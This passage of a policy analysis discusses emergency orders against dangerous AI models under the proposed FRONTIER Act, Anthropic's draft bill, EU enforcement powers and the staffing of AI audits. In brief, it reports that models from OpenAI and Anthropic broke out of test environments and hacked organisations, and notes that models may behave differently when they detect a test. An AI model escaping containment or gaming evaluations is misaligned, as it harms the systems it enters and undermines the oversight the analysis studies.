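| 40 | Latest date for a decision, if Aldous asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, if a final order has not replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary has renewed it |

A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. If the Secretary had published methods for judging such risks, the finding would have to apply them, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish these methods.

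These deadlines protect developers from an indefinite shutdown, but a missed deadline could put a dangerous model back on sale. If Aldous asked for a hearing and the Secretary hadn't decided by day 45, the order would lapse, however dangerous the model. The Secretary couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts, and can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force. One short extension, with a judge's approval, would prevent this.

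An order could be narrow. For example, the Secretary could stop Aldous's model from answering biology questions for unverified users, or allow its use only with a particular safeguard. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe a fix, if one exists.

By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model, such as fine-tuned or compressed copies, and any model later trained in substantial part on its outputs. Otherwise Aldous could evade the order by making a trivial change and releasing the model under a new name.

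Internal use is harder to police than public use. Customers would notice within minutes if Aldous failed to take its chatbot offline, but only its staff would know whether engineers were still using the model. For a very large developer, the Secretary could learn more from an IVO, because the Under Secretary for AI Security can order an extra assessment, but Section 8 provides no inspector for a smaller lab like Lowmoor.

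The maximum civil fine is $10 million per violation per day, less than half of the $22 million Aldous takes in each day. Prison is the stronger deterrent, because anyone who wilfully broke an order could be sentenced to up to ten years. A court would also have to order compliance once the government showed a violation.

### Getting an order lifted

The Secretary would have to lift an order once the developer met its conditions or the danger had passed. Aldous could apply for this at any time and would get an answer within 14 days, though the Secretary could summarily reject a repeat application that offered nothing new.

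According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying a provisional order at the hearing on it. That burden is light because the bill requires only "adequate evidence" and the Secretary makes the decision, though an officer the Secretary picks may conduct the hearing.

Aldous could not go to court until the Secretary issued a final order, except to argue that the section or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. After that, a federal court in Washington would have to set a schedule within ten days, but the order would stay in force unless the judge decided otherwise. The judge could overturn it only if it was unlawful or unreasonable, not merely because they would have weighed the evidence differently. In court, the burden would therefore in effect move to Aldous.

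The bar on early lawsuits is the section's worst feature. Forty-five days without sales would cost Aldous almost $1 billion if the model earned all the company's revenue. If the Secretary then let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, apparently no court could decide whether the evidence had been adequate. The Secretary wouldn't have to publish a provisional order either. The June shutdown lasted only 19 days, so a provisional order could have imposed it without a public explanation or ordinary court review, though Congress and Anthropic would at least have received the reasons.

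Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* treats the June case as an example of the uncertainty caused by the lack of a clear statute. But the exclusivity clause might not have prevented that case, because it would apply only when officials alleged imminent catastrophic risk. They could avoid Section 8's strict procedure by saying they were acting against a lesser security problem.

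### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would require the government to go to court before blocking a model. The Commerce Department could seek a block only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

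To block a model, the department would have to make a detailed case to a federal judge, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

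Anthropic's draft bill also has a 72-hour reporting duty, but a weaker one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that evaluators must report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator that found the danger in the second week of a ten-week assessment could apparently wait eight more weeks. Evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. These weaknesses matter for blocking a model because the evaluator is probably the government's only source of information inside the lab, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

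The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim argues that this might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. But he thinks the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the standard for using it can't be so high that the government never does. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He promised to revise the wording on state laws and to make clear that states could regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. On blocking models, he promised only further discussion.

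Cimino's concern about abuse is reasonable, especially after June. The draft's new procedure would require officials to go before a judge. But he also said that the draft leaves export controls in place, so an administration in a hurry could avoid the judge by repeating what it did in June.

In most US workplaces, the Labor Department must ask a court to stop an imminently dangerous activity, though a judge can act without hearing the employer first. But in a mine, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can order people out at once. The mine rule seems the better model for frontier AI, because a delay of a few days could allow an irreversible disaster. Mowshowitz likewise wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court soon afterwards.

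The FRONTIER Act could get close to this with one change. An order would still take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court immediately, and the order would lapse after 14 days unless a judge found that the government had good evidence. An unjustified order would then cost Aldous about $300 million instead of almost $1 billion. The judge would also have to weigh the harm on both sides.

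### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can act against an AI model without going to court first. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under the AI Act it can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The provider can challenge such a decision in the EU's courts, but doing so doesn't automatically suspend it.

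The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Aldous, the maximum would be $240 million, or about 11 days' revenue. The Commission can fine a company merely for refusing an information request, which is important because most of the evidence is on the company's own computers.

So far the Commission has only asked questions. On 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was talking to the two companies about break-ins by their models. In August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first step under the new powers, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily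 handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The topics included security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the companies' models broke into any organisation based in the EU.

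The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that both companies' models broke out during tests. Some lawyers therefore think the Act does not cover the break-ins. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

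The answer should depend partly on which model was running. If it was already on sale in the EU, its provider had a duty to assess and reduce its risks, and a later test is hard to describe as work done before release. If the model was unreleased, the companies have the stronger argument. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase naturally means a deliberate trial, and neither company meant its model to leave the test environment. The companies could also object to fines for break-ins before 2 August, although the duties had applied for a year by then.

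The exemption is needed because researchers couldn't work if every experiment required the paperwork of a commercial product, but it makes little sense to apply it to harm outside the laboratory. A chemistry lab may also do research without a product licence, but that doesn't excuse it from polluting the neighbours' water. If the companies' reading is correct, the EU should amend the exemption so that it ends when a model enters someone else's system. Even then, a ban on sales wouldn't affect a model that a company uses only in California, so the Commission would have to rely on fines.

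### Waymo and California's freeways

Regulators can restrict an AI system without stopping it altogether, as California has done with driverless cars. Companies need the state's permission to run them on public roads, and the state can limit that permission later. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

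The cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. Waymo went further than the state required by pausing driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It has also recalled its cars' software several times to correct safety defects. A recall requires a manufacturer to report and repair a defect, but it doesn't usually take the cars off the road before the repair.

In Waymo's own analyses, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Even allowing for the company's interest in the result, this is strong evidence against banning the cars everywhere, because many passengers would otherwise ride with a human driver.

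It is much weaker evidence about the problem that worried California, because a car can have an excellent average record and still mishandle a police roadblock, which it may meet once in a million miles. Deaths are also much harder to compare than injuries, because American drivers average only about one death per 80 million miles. A fleet must drive many hundreds of millions of miles before its death rate can be usefully compared with theirs.

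California's decision therefore seems sensible. The state restricted the cars where they had failed, without waiting for an injury, and let them keep running where the evidence was good. An AI regulator would often lack two advantages the state had: police officers saw the failures happen, and freeways are easy to separate from city streets. If a company can't reliably restrict only some of its users, all of them can lose access, as happened in June when Anthropic responded to an order that covered only foreign nationals.

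### Stopping a safe model

Suppose Aldous's model brings the public $20 billion in benefits a year. Suspending it for 45 days would then cost about $2.5 billion. Limiting biology answers to verified users for the same period would cost perhaps 2% of that, or $50 million. The table shows how likely a disaster in those 45 days would have to be for each order to be worthwhile, assuming the order would certainly prevent it.

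| Order | Cost to the public | Disaster costing $5 trillion | Disaster costing $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the whole model | $2.5 billion | 1 in 2,000 | Never worthwhile |
| Limit biology answers | $50 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |

When the risk is a pandemic, the government should act long before it is sure. Requiring it to prove that disaster is more likely than not would be far too strict. But if officials suspended models whenever the chance of disaster reached one in 2,000, almost every suspension would look like a mistake afterwards, and Congress might take the power away before it was really needed. Narrow orders are easier to defend and do much less harm when they turn out to be unnecessary.

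Shutting down a widely used model would do more harm than a disaster that only just meets the legal minimum of $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require the Secretary to choose the narrowest order that would work. Adding that requirement would protect users as well as developers.

An order is also less useful if attackers can switch to another company's model. If Anthropic was right that competing models had the same flaw in June, shutting down its two models probably prevented very little. Before acting, the Secretary should have to check whether attackers could switch, and might need to restrict several models at once.

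### Acting too late

An order can make Aldous turn off its own servers, but it can't erase copies of the model held elsewhere. Suppose Lowmoor publishes its model's weights on a Monday, and 40,000 people download them before the Secretary issues an order on Thursday. The order would bind Lowmoor, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. It would not bind a stranger who already had the weights and worked alone. The clause on modified models wouldn't change this, because it applies the order to more versions of the model but not to more people.

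The Secretary might be able to issue separate orders to companies that had trained the downloaded model further, since the bill could count them as frontier developers. Section 8 would not cover someone who only ran the model, because they would have trained nothing, and in practice it would not reach a thief in another country either. The government could no longer stop the model, but it could warn hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers to strengthen their defences.

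For published weights, the only useful time to act is before release. The bill would let a developer publish its safety report on the day of release, so the government might learn of the danger only after downloads had begun. Requiring permission for every release would heavily burden open research, which lets outsiders study and improve models. A lighter rule would require developers to send the Secretary a risk assessment and the planned release date 30 days before publishing weights. Lowmoor could publish on schedule unless the Secretary issued an order, and the government would have a month to issue one before the weights were public.

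## The people, money and methods that audits would need

Thirty days' notice before a release helps only if someone can test the model in that time, and few people can do it well. An adequacy assessment of a company like Aldous, the invented chatbot developer, requires biologists, computer security specialists, people who know how developers train models, and investigators who notice when a manager avoids a question. AI companies want to hire many of the same people.

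### Who could do the work today

Anthropic and OpenAI have together named six outside organisations that assess them with special access: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Accenture. Including groups that test for a single danger, such as skill at hacking, might bring the total to two dozen. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators, though not all the signatories evaluate AI for a living.

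METR had roughly 30 employees in 2025. If it has since doubled to about 60, the six who work inside Anthropic are a tenth of its staff, and sending six to each of seven developers would take 42. Most of its funding comes from donations, and it has generally declined payment from the companies it evaluates. This protects its independence but makes it hard for METR to grow.

Evaluators funded by donations still depend on developers for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember, told a reporter that evaluators feel they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". A mandate would help a little because a developer would have to admit some auditor, but it could still choose the most lenient one.

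The largest accounting firms have enough staff to audit AI labs. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that backed the Illinois law, says in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that labs could use Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. These four firms employ about 1.5 million people and already check companies against written rules by sampling records and interviewing staff, which is most of what Illinois requires.

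In *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (The Korea Times, 2026), James and Chase Malackowski argue that accounting firms can hire technical staff but will struggle to fit the staff's expertise into an auditing method. The Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company, so they have a stake in this market. They also say that many evaluation labs have research relationships with developers, and that the Illinois law forbids such relationships. This overstates the law, which forbids financial interests but doesn't mention research.

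The accounting firms also have conflicts of interest. PwC began reselling the business version of ChatGPT in 2024, and Deloitte agreed in 2025 to give Anthropic's Claude to more than 470,000 staff. As a reseller, PwC earns more when OpenAI's products sell well, but it is unclear whether that counts as a "financial interest" in OpenAI.

Testing laboratories such as Germany's TÜV companies have certified boilers and lifts for over a century. *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a white paper from their association, TÜV-Verband, calls for independent checks of frontier AI and for building up the skills to do them, which suggests those skills are still scarce.

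| Type of assessor | Staff | What it does well | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators, such as METR | Dozens | Testing frontier models | People, steady income, experience of formal audits |
| Large accounting firms | Hundreds of thousands each | Checking records against rules | Experience of AI safety |
| Testing laboratories, such as the TÜV companies | Thousands | Repeatable tests and inspections | Experience of frontier models |

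Joint teams seem the most likely answer. Illinois lets an auditor qualify by having experience employing or contracting with experts, so an accounting firm could run the audit and hire a specialist for the technical questions. But if all four firms hire the same ten specialists, Illinois will still have only ten people who can tell whether a safety test was any good.

### An estimate of the staff required

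The estimate below covers the two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. It rests on five assumptions:

- **Companies.** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceXAI are the obvious candidates, though not all of them publish their training compute. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance might also qualify, as might a few labs like the invented Lowmoor.
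- **Reports.** Every large developer needs one compliance audit a year. Each very large developer also gets an adequacy report every six months, or every three months in the high case.
- **Staff for a compliance audit.** The range is two to eight people working full time for a year.
- **Staff for adequacy assessments.** The low figure is METR's six people at Anthropic. It is probably too low, because Anthropic relies on SecureBio and Accenture as well. The middle figure of 15 allows three people for each of five subjects: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, protection of model weights, and management. The high figure doubles that.
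- **Cost.** Each person costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| Very large developers among them | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Reports per year | 17 | 24 | 55 |
| Staff per compliance audit | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Staff per very large developer for adequacy assessments | 6 | 15 | 30 |
| Total full-time staff | 44 | 145 | 420 |
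| Yearly cost | $22 million | $73 million | $210 million |

The staff needed for each adequacy assessment is the least certain figure and the one that affects the total most. Raising it from 6 to 30, with the other assumptions at their middle values, increases the total from 82 to 250. Raising the number of very large developers from 5 to 10 increases the total only from 115 to 190.

The supply is even harder to estimate. If the five specialist organisations among the six named have 20 to 60 employees each, and half of those employees could do technical work on an assessment, 50 to 150 people would be available. They could cover the low case, but could cover the middle case only if nearly all of them gave up their research and voluntary testing. The high case would require far more people.

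Illinois's audits would be much easier to staff. The state's $500 million revenue threshold would probably limit them to about ten companies at most, which would require 40 auditors at four per company. If one person on each team needs deep knowledge of frontier models, ten experts are enough, and accountants can do the rest of the work.

Finding people for audits would be harder than finding the money, because the very large companies can outbid any auditor for staff. Ten companies that only just qualified as very large would together spend about $33 billion a year on AI, and even the high estimate is 0.6% of that.

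AI could also reduce the number of people an audit needs, because models can read transcripts, write test questions and try attacks much faster than people can. If models did half the work, the middle estimate would fall to about 73 people. The reduction may be smaller, because auditors would use some of the freed time to test more and somebody has to check the AI's work. That check is especially important if Aldous's auditor uses a model from Aldous or a competitor.

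### Government staff and budgets

The EU's AI Office has more legal power over frontier developers than any American agency, and about 40 staff to exercise it. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, cited a parliamentary answer from before August 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36 people in July. New York Times reporting, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), put the figure at about 40 in September and found that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement.

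If the safety unit alone handled the replies to the Commission's August information requests, it would have little more than one person per company, even counting the staff it needs for testing.

The Commission is adding staff. Fortune (2026) reported in July that 38 more people would begin monitoring AI companies, and MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* described a plan to hire 53, partly to centralise enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends 160 supervisors for general-purpose models by 2030. If all 38 joined the 40 in the safety unit, the total would be 78, about half that number. Lawfare adds that qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer, so the office can't simply contract the work out.

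Five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The office had also had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Since August it has been able to demand access, but it can't make much use of that power without staff who know what to look for in a model.

Britain's AI Security Institute is better equipped, although it has no power to compel anyone. It says it has about £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would pay for at most 20 people at $500,000 each. The bill that a House committee advanced in June would authorise funding for the center, Roll Call reported, but Congress would still have to provide the money in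 a separate law.

Low government pay makes recruitment harder. Most US federal employees can't earn much more than $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies offer experienced researchers several times that. Governments can offer access to classified information and a sense of public service, which attract some people, but probably not enough to staff both an oversight body and a private auditing industry.

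### Europe's missing notified bodies and standards

The EU's shortage of assessors affects products much more ordinary than frontier models, such as software that reads medical scans. Taylor reported in *Euro Roundup* (2025) that the association of medical-device notified bodies warned of too little capacity to review AI devices, which could hinder the whole Act.

The association, Team-NB, later said its members might need a new designation under the AI Act. Countries can't begin designating them until the EU and national governments have adopted further rules, which Team-NB thought might happen in early 2027. If that is right, no medical-device bodies hold a designation under the Act in December 2026.

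The dates leave very little time for certification. Suppose designating a notified body starts in February 2027 and takes a year, and checking a device takes another year. A manufacturer that applied on the day its notified body qualified would get its certificate in February 2029, six months after the duties for AI in regulated products begin. Makers of facial recognition software would be worse off, because they can't assess themselves without harmonised standards and their duties begin in December 2027, two months before the first notified body would qualify.

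The EU had too few qualified assessors when its new rules for medical devices took effect in 2021. About 20 notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices, had qualified, fewer than half as many as under the old rules. The EU later postponed the deadlines for devices already on the market by several years.

Germany, which has some of Europe's largest testing companies, is also late. Its upper house cleared the national law on AI supervision only in July 2026. The TÜV association welcomed the law and asked the government to build up the designation process quickly, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026).

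The technical standards are behind too. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but no draft reached public consultation until that October, when the one on quality management did. They were still late when the European Union postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026.

Without a standard for what evidence is enough, each notified body has to work that out for itself. Each assessment then takes longer, which makes the shortage of people worse.

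### What the tests can't yet show

Even a fully staffed auditor has to rely on tests that may not predict what happens in use. Researchers at the University of Oxford tested this with medical advice. Working alone, the AI models identified relevant conditions in about 95% of the cases. When nearly 1,300 members of the public worked through the same cases, those who used the models identified relevant conditions at most 35% of the time, no better than those who used their usual methods. Some users left out important details, and some ignored good suggestions.

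A quiz about laboratory methods could mislead an auditor in the same way. It might overstate how much Aldous's model would help a novice who doesn't know what to ask, and understate how much the model would help a trained biologist, who could correct its mistakes and give it better tools than the testers did. A trial with real people is more informative, but it takes months, and Aldous may replace the model before the results arrive.

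Test results also go out of date when a model is updated, and repeating the tests takes staff. If Aldous updates its model 12 times a year and a full set of tests takes an expert 30 working days, testing every update in full would take 360 working days a year. That is more than one and a half full-time experts for this set of tests alone. The auditor could instead run three days of automated tests on every update and repeat the full set only for the two updates that changed the scores most, which would take 96 days. But an update could create a danger that the automated tests don't cover.

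A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so good behaviour during one is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere than it appears.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post, argues that experts who can't agree on how likely extinction is, or on how to make AI safe, are in no position to run an evaluation regime. It proposes barring companies from research that risks killing everyone unless they can first prove it safe.

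The description of the science is largely fair. But an auditor doesn't need a theory of extinction to find that a filter fails half the time, or that a company guards its model weights badly. The proposed rule would face the same measurement problem, because a company would need some kind of test to prove that its research was safe. The rule would settle only who loses when the tests are inconclusive. That still matters, and the uncertainty is a good reason to put more of the burden on the developer when the possible harm is very large.

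### Training auditors and paying for it

The most developed plan for an auditing profession is the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It counts 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion in economic output in 2024. The companies average only about 24 employees each, though, and outside assessors are a relatively small part of the market. The firms also reported trouble finding staff who combine knowledge of machine learning, law and standards.

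The quality of what these companies sell is unclear. Britain's national accreditation service has not approved any of the organisations that issue certificates for AI assurance. The roadmap cites an estimate by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

The government considered three ways to raise quality:

| Approach | What it certifies | The government's view |
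|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The individual auditor | Best option for now, but needs groundwork first |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Premature; standards are new and methods still changing |
| Accreditation | The audit firm | Premature; firms' services vary too much |

The government therefore planned a consortium that would spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics, helping to define the skills auditors need, and listing the information they require from clients. A certificate or register could follow, perhaps starting with auditors. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

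This order is sensible but slow. If certificates came first, customers would wrongly conclude that experts agreed on good practice. A code of ethics won't give anyone the skills to test a frontier model, and £11 million is only about 1% of the market's yearly output. The plan would probably help buyers of hiring tools more than it would help people worried about catastrophic risk.

Assessors learn mostly by working with experts, so the number who leave matters as much as the number who are trained. Suppose 100 people can do this work, every four of them train one newcomer a year, and 15% leave each year for AI companies. The group grows by 10% a year and doubles in about seven years. If only 5% left each year, it would double in less than four. Spending on salaries may therefore add more assessors than spending on courses.

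Developers could pay for both. Fifty trainees at $150,000 each would cost $7.5 million a year, and a 0.1% levy on Aldous's AI spending would more than cover that. The EU already charges the largest online platforms for their supervision under the Digital Services Act, but it caps each fee at 0.05% of worldwide net income. That cap would work poorly for AI. Aldous spends about $13 billion a year on AI and takes in $8 billion, so it has no net income and would pay nothing.

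### Waiting for auditors to exist

Lawmakers can also give the profession time. Illinois left 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audit year. That is long enough for an accounting firm to prepare a team, but probably not for a newcomer to become an expert on biological risks from AI.

The FRONTIER Act would not require adequacy assessments until a year after the government licenses an IVO that can take on a client. The delay avoids ordering companies to buy a service that nobody sells. This is a real risk because, by the middle estimate, adequacy assessments alone would need 105 people.

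Licensing a single IVO would start the compliance period for every very large developer, even if that IVO could take only one client. Suppose the first IVO can take two developers and no other gets a licence within the year. If seven companies count as very large developers, five of them would be breaking the law through no fault of their own, and each could owe up to $1 million a day. The Under Secretary for AI Security would then have to ignore the violations or rush to license weak applicants. It would be better to phase in the duty as audit capacity grows, starting with the developers whose models seem most dangerous.

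The condition also makes it easy for opponents to prevent assessments from ever starting. An administration that disliked the law could find a fault in every application. Developers could block a licence, even unintentionally, by hiring away the applicant's best people. Congress could require government scientists to begin the assessments themselves if no IVO had a licence by a set date, perhaps three years after enactment. That would give the government a reason to license good applicants promptly, and to hire scientists in case it didn't.

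The Government Accountability Office's first yearly report on the IVO market would be due a year after enactment. That is only six months after the deadline for the licensing rules, so there might not be any licensed firms yet. Later reports would be more useful, but nobody would have to act on them.

Compliance audits would start on schedule whether or not good auditors existed.

### Whether a mandate creates a profession

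The optimistic view is that requiring audits would lead to more auditors. The Malackowskis compare AI with electricity in the 1890s, when fires led to the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago. They also cite the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which they credit with building a profession around company accounts. On this view, accounting firms and universities won't invest in training AI auditors until they know that someone has to hire them, so a mature profession would take a very long time to develop if audits weren't required first.

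The historical examples support a more limited claim. The insurers who backed Underwriters Laboratories would lose money if a product it approved burned down a building, so they wanted accurate tests. The laboratory could also check its results by trying to set things on fire. The accounting profession was decades old when the law made audits compulsory in 1933, and most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already hired outside auditors. The Malackowskis themselves say that people first learn to measure something and a profession then grows around the measurement, but there is still no such measurement for catastrophic risk from AI.

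The pessimistic view is that a mandate issued too early leads to audits that are only a formality. Companies need a signature by a certain date, firms compete to supply it cheaply, and weak methods become normal before anyone has developed better ones. Auditing firms, once established, would then resist stricter standards. New York City's law on hiring tools gives this view some support. It quickly created a market for bias audits, and some auditors in that market tested tools with random numbers.

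Europe's audits of online platforms fit both views. In the first round, every platform hired an auditor, and nearly all the auditors found problems. This is good evidence that a mandate can produce enough auditors to check compliance with specific duties. But requiring the same auditors to judge systemic risks didn't make them any better at it.

The optimists are probably right about compliance audits, and Illinois was reasonable to set a date before the profession existed. The pessimists have the better argument about adequacy assessments, and that duty should grow with the number of people who can do the work. In both cases, auditors are more likely to develop good habits if someone checks their early work. Illinois has not given any agency this job. Repeating two of ten Illinois audits in 2028 would take at most eight people for a year, or $4 million on the assumptions above, and would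 show early which firms were careless.
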